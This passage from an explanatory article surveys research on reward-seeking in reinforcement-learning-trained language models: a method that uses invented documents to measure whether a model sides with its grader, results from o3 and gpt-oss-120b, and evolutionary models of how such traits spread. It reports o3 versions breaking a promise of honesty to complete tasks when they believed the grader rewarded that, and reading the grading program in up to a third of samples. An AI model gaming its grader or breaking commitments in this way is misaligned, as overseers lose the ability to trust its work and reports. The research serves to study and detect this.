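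Two copies of a model are trained on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents report that the grader prefers one behaviour and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate.

The two authorities need to conflict because, in early tests, models that learned only what one authority preferred often inferred that the others agreed. A change in behaviour therefore didn't show which authority's preferences the model was following.

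The researchers then compare how often the two copies show the behaviour:

gap = logit(rate if the grader prefers it) − logit(rate if the other authority prefers it)

Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), which keeps the measure useful when a rate is already close to 0 or 1. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority each time.

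They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
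| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap, calculated with the formula above, grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the documents about honesty. The late version could behave well, but did so much more often when it believed the grader would reward it.

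Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral habits, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tasks raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

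These findings apply to the tasks tested and to models without safety training. They may also depend on the model. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable reward-seeker, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

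### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Several recent papers borrow equations from evolutionary biology to predict which habits will spread during training. If a share p of a model's attempts shows some trait, the simplest version is

change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose attempts with the trait earn 1 more unit of reward on average than attempts without it. The right-hand side is about 0.01 when 1% of attempts show the trait and 0.25 when half of them do, so a rare trait spreads slowly at first and then much faster. If no attempt shows the trait, it can't spread, however much reward it would earn.

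A trait can become more common because it is correlated with what earns the higher reward, even if it doesn't cause that reward. In a simulated example from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended on the quality of an action, and the trait was only correlated with quality. The trait still became more common, and the equation closely tracked its rise. If the three-route robot happened to flash its lights on most trips along route B, rewarding those trips could teach it to flash its lights.

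*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a related equation to a larger system. The equation combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how much better it scores than the alternatives. From measurements taken only at the start of training, it predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. An operator could use such a forecast to reject a reward function before paying for a full training run.

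Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a training run has 1,000 updates split evenly among its environments. With one environment, up to 1,000 updates can reinforce a trick that works only there, and just as many can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader wants. With 100 environments, each local trick gets only about 10 updates, but the general habit can still get 1,000 if practice in one environment carries over to the others.

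*Physics of RL* explores this argument with an earlier mathematical model. In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat the local trick if it earns more at the start or if the model being trained gets better at it faster. Adding environments helps reward-seeking further if it has either advantage and carries over between environments at least as well as the local tricks do. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant.

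The model makes two strong assumptions: that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at one kind doesn't help with the other. *Physics of RL* treats the details as provisional and proposes experiments to measure how well each kind of skill carries over. The o3 results fit the prediction, since o3 sided with the grader more often as training went on, but they don't show that the variety of environments caused the increase. Testing that would take runs with the same amount of training and different numbers of environments.

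### How far the small worlds carry over

Any agent that adds up rewards over time can have an incentive to loop, end an episode early or linger in one place. These problems matter less when a language model gets a single score at the end of each attempt, because there are no intermediate rewards to collect repeatedly. They become relevant again if the operator adds rewards for intermediate steps.

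The problem with detectors carries over more directly to language models, because a final score still depends on what the grader can check. A language model also has more ways to find what the grader misses. A Q-learner has to find the strip its detector doesn't cover by chance, whereas a language model with access to files may look for the grading program. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples.

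Small worlds are a poorer guide to how an exploit changes or disappears. The three-route robot changes its estimates only when it receives different rewards, so if an operator removes the bonus for the safe cell, the robot should unlearn the loop as long as it keeps exploring. The o3 versions changed their behaviour after training on documents, without any new reward for that behaviour. Further reinforcement learning may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores as highly as one that shares the developer's aims.
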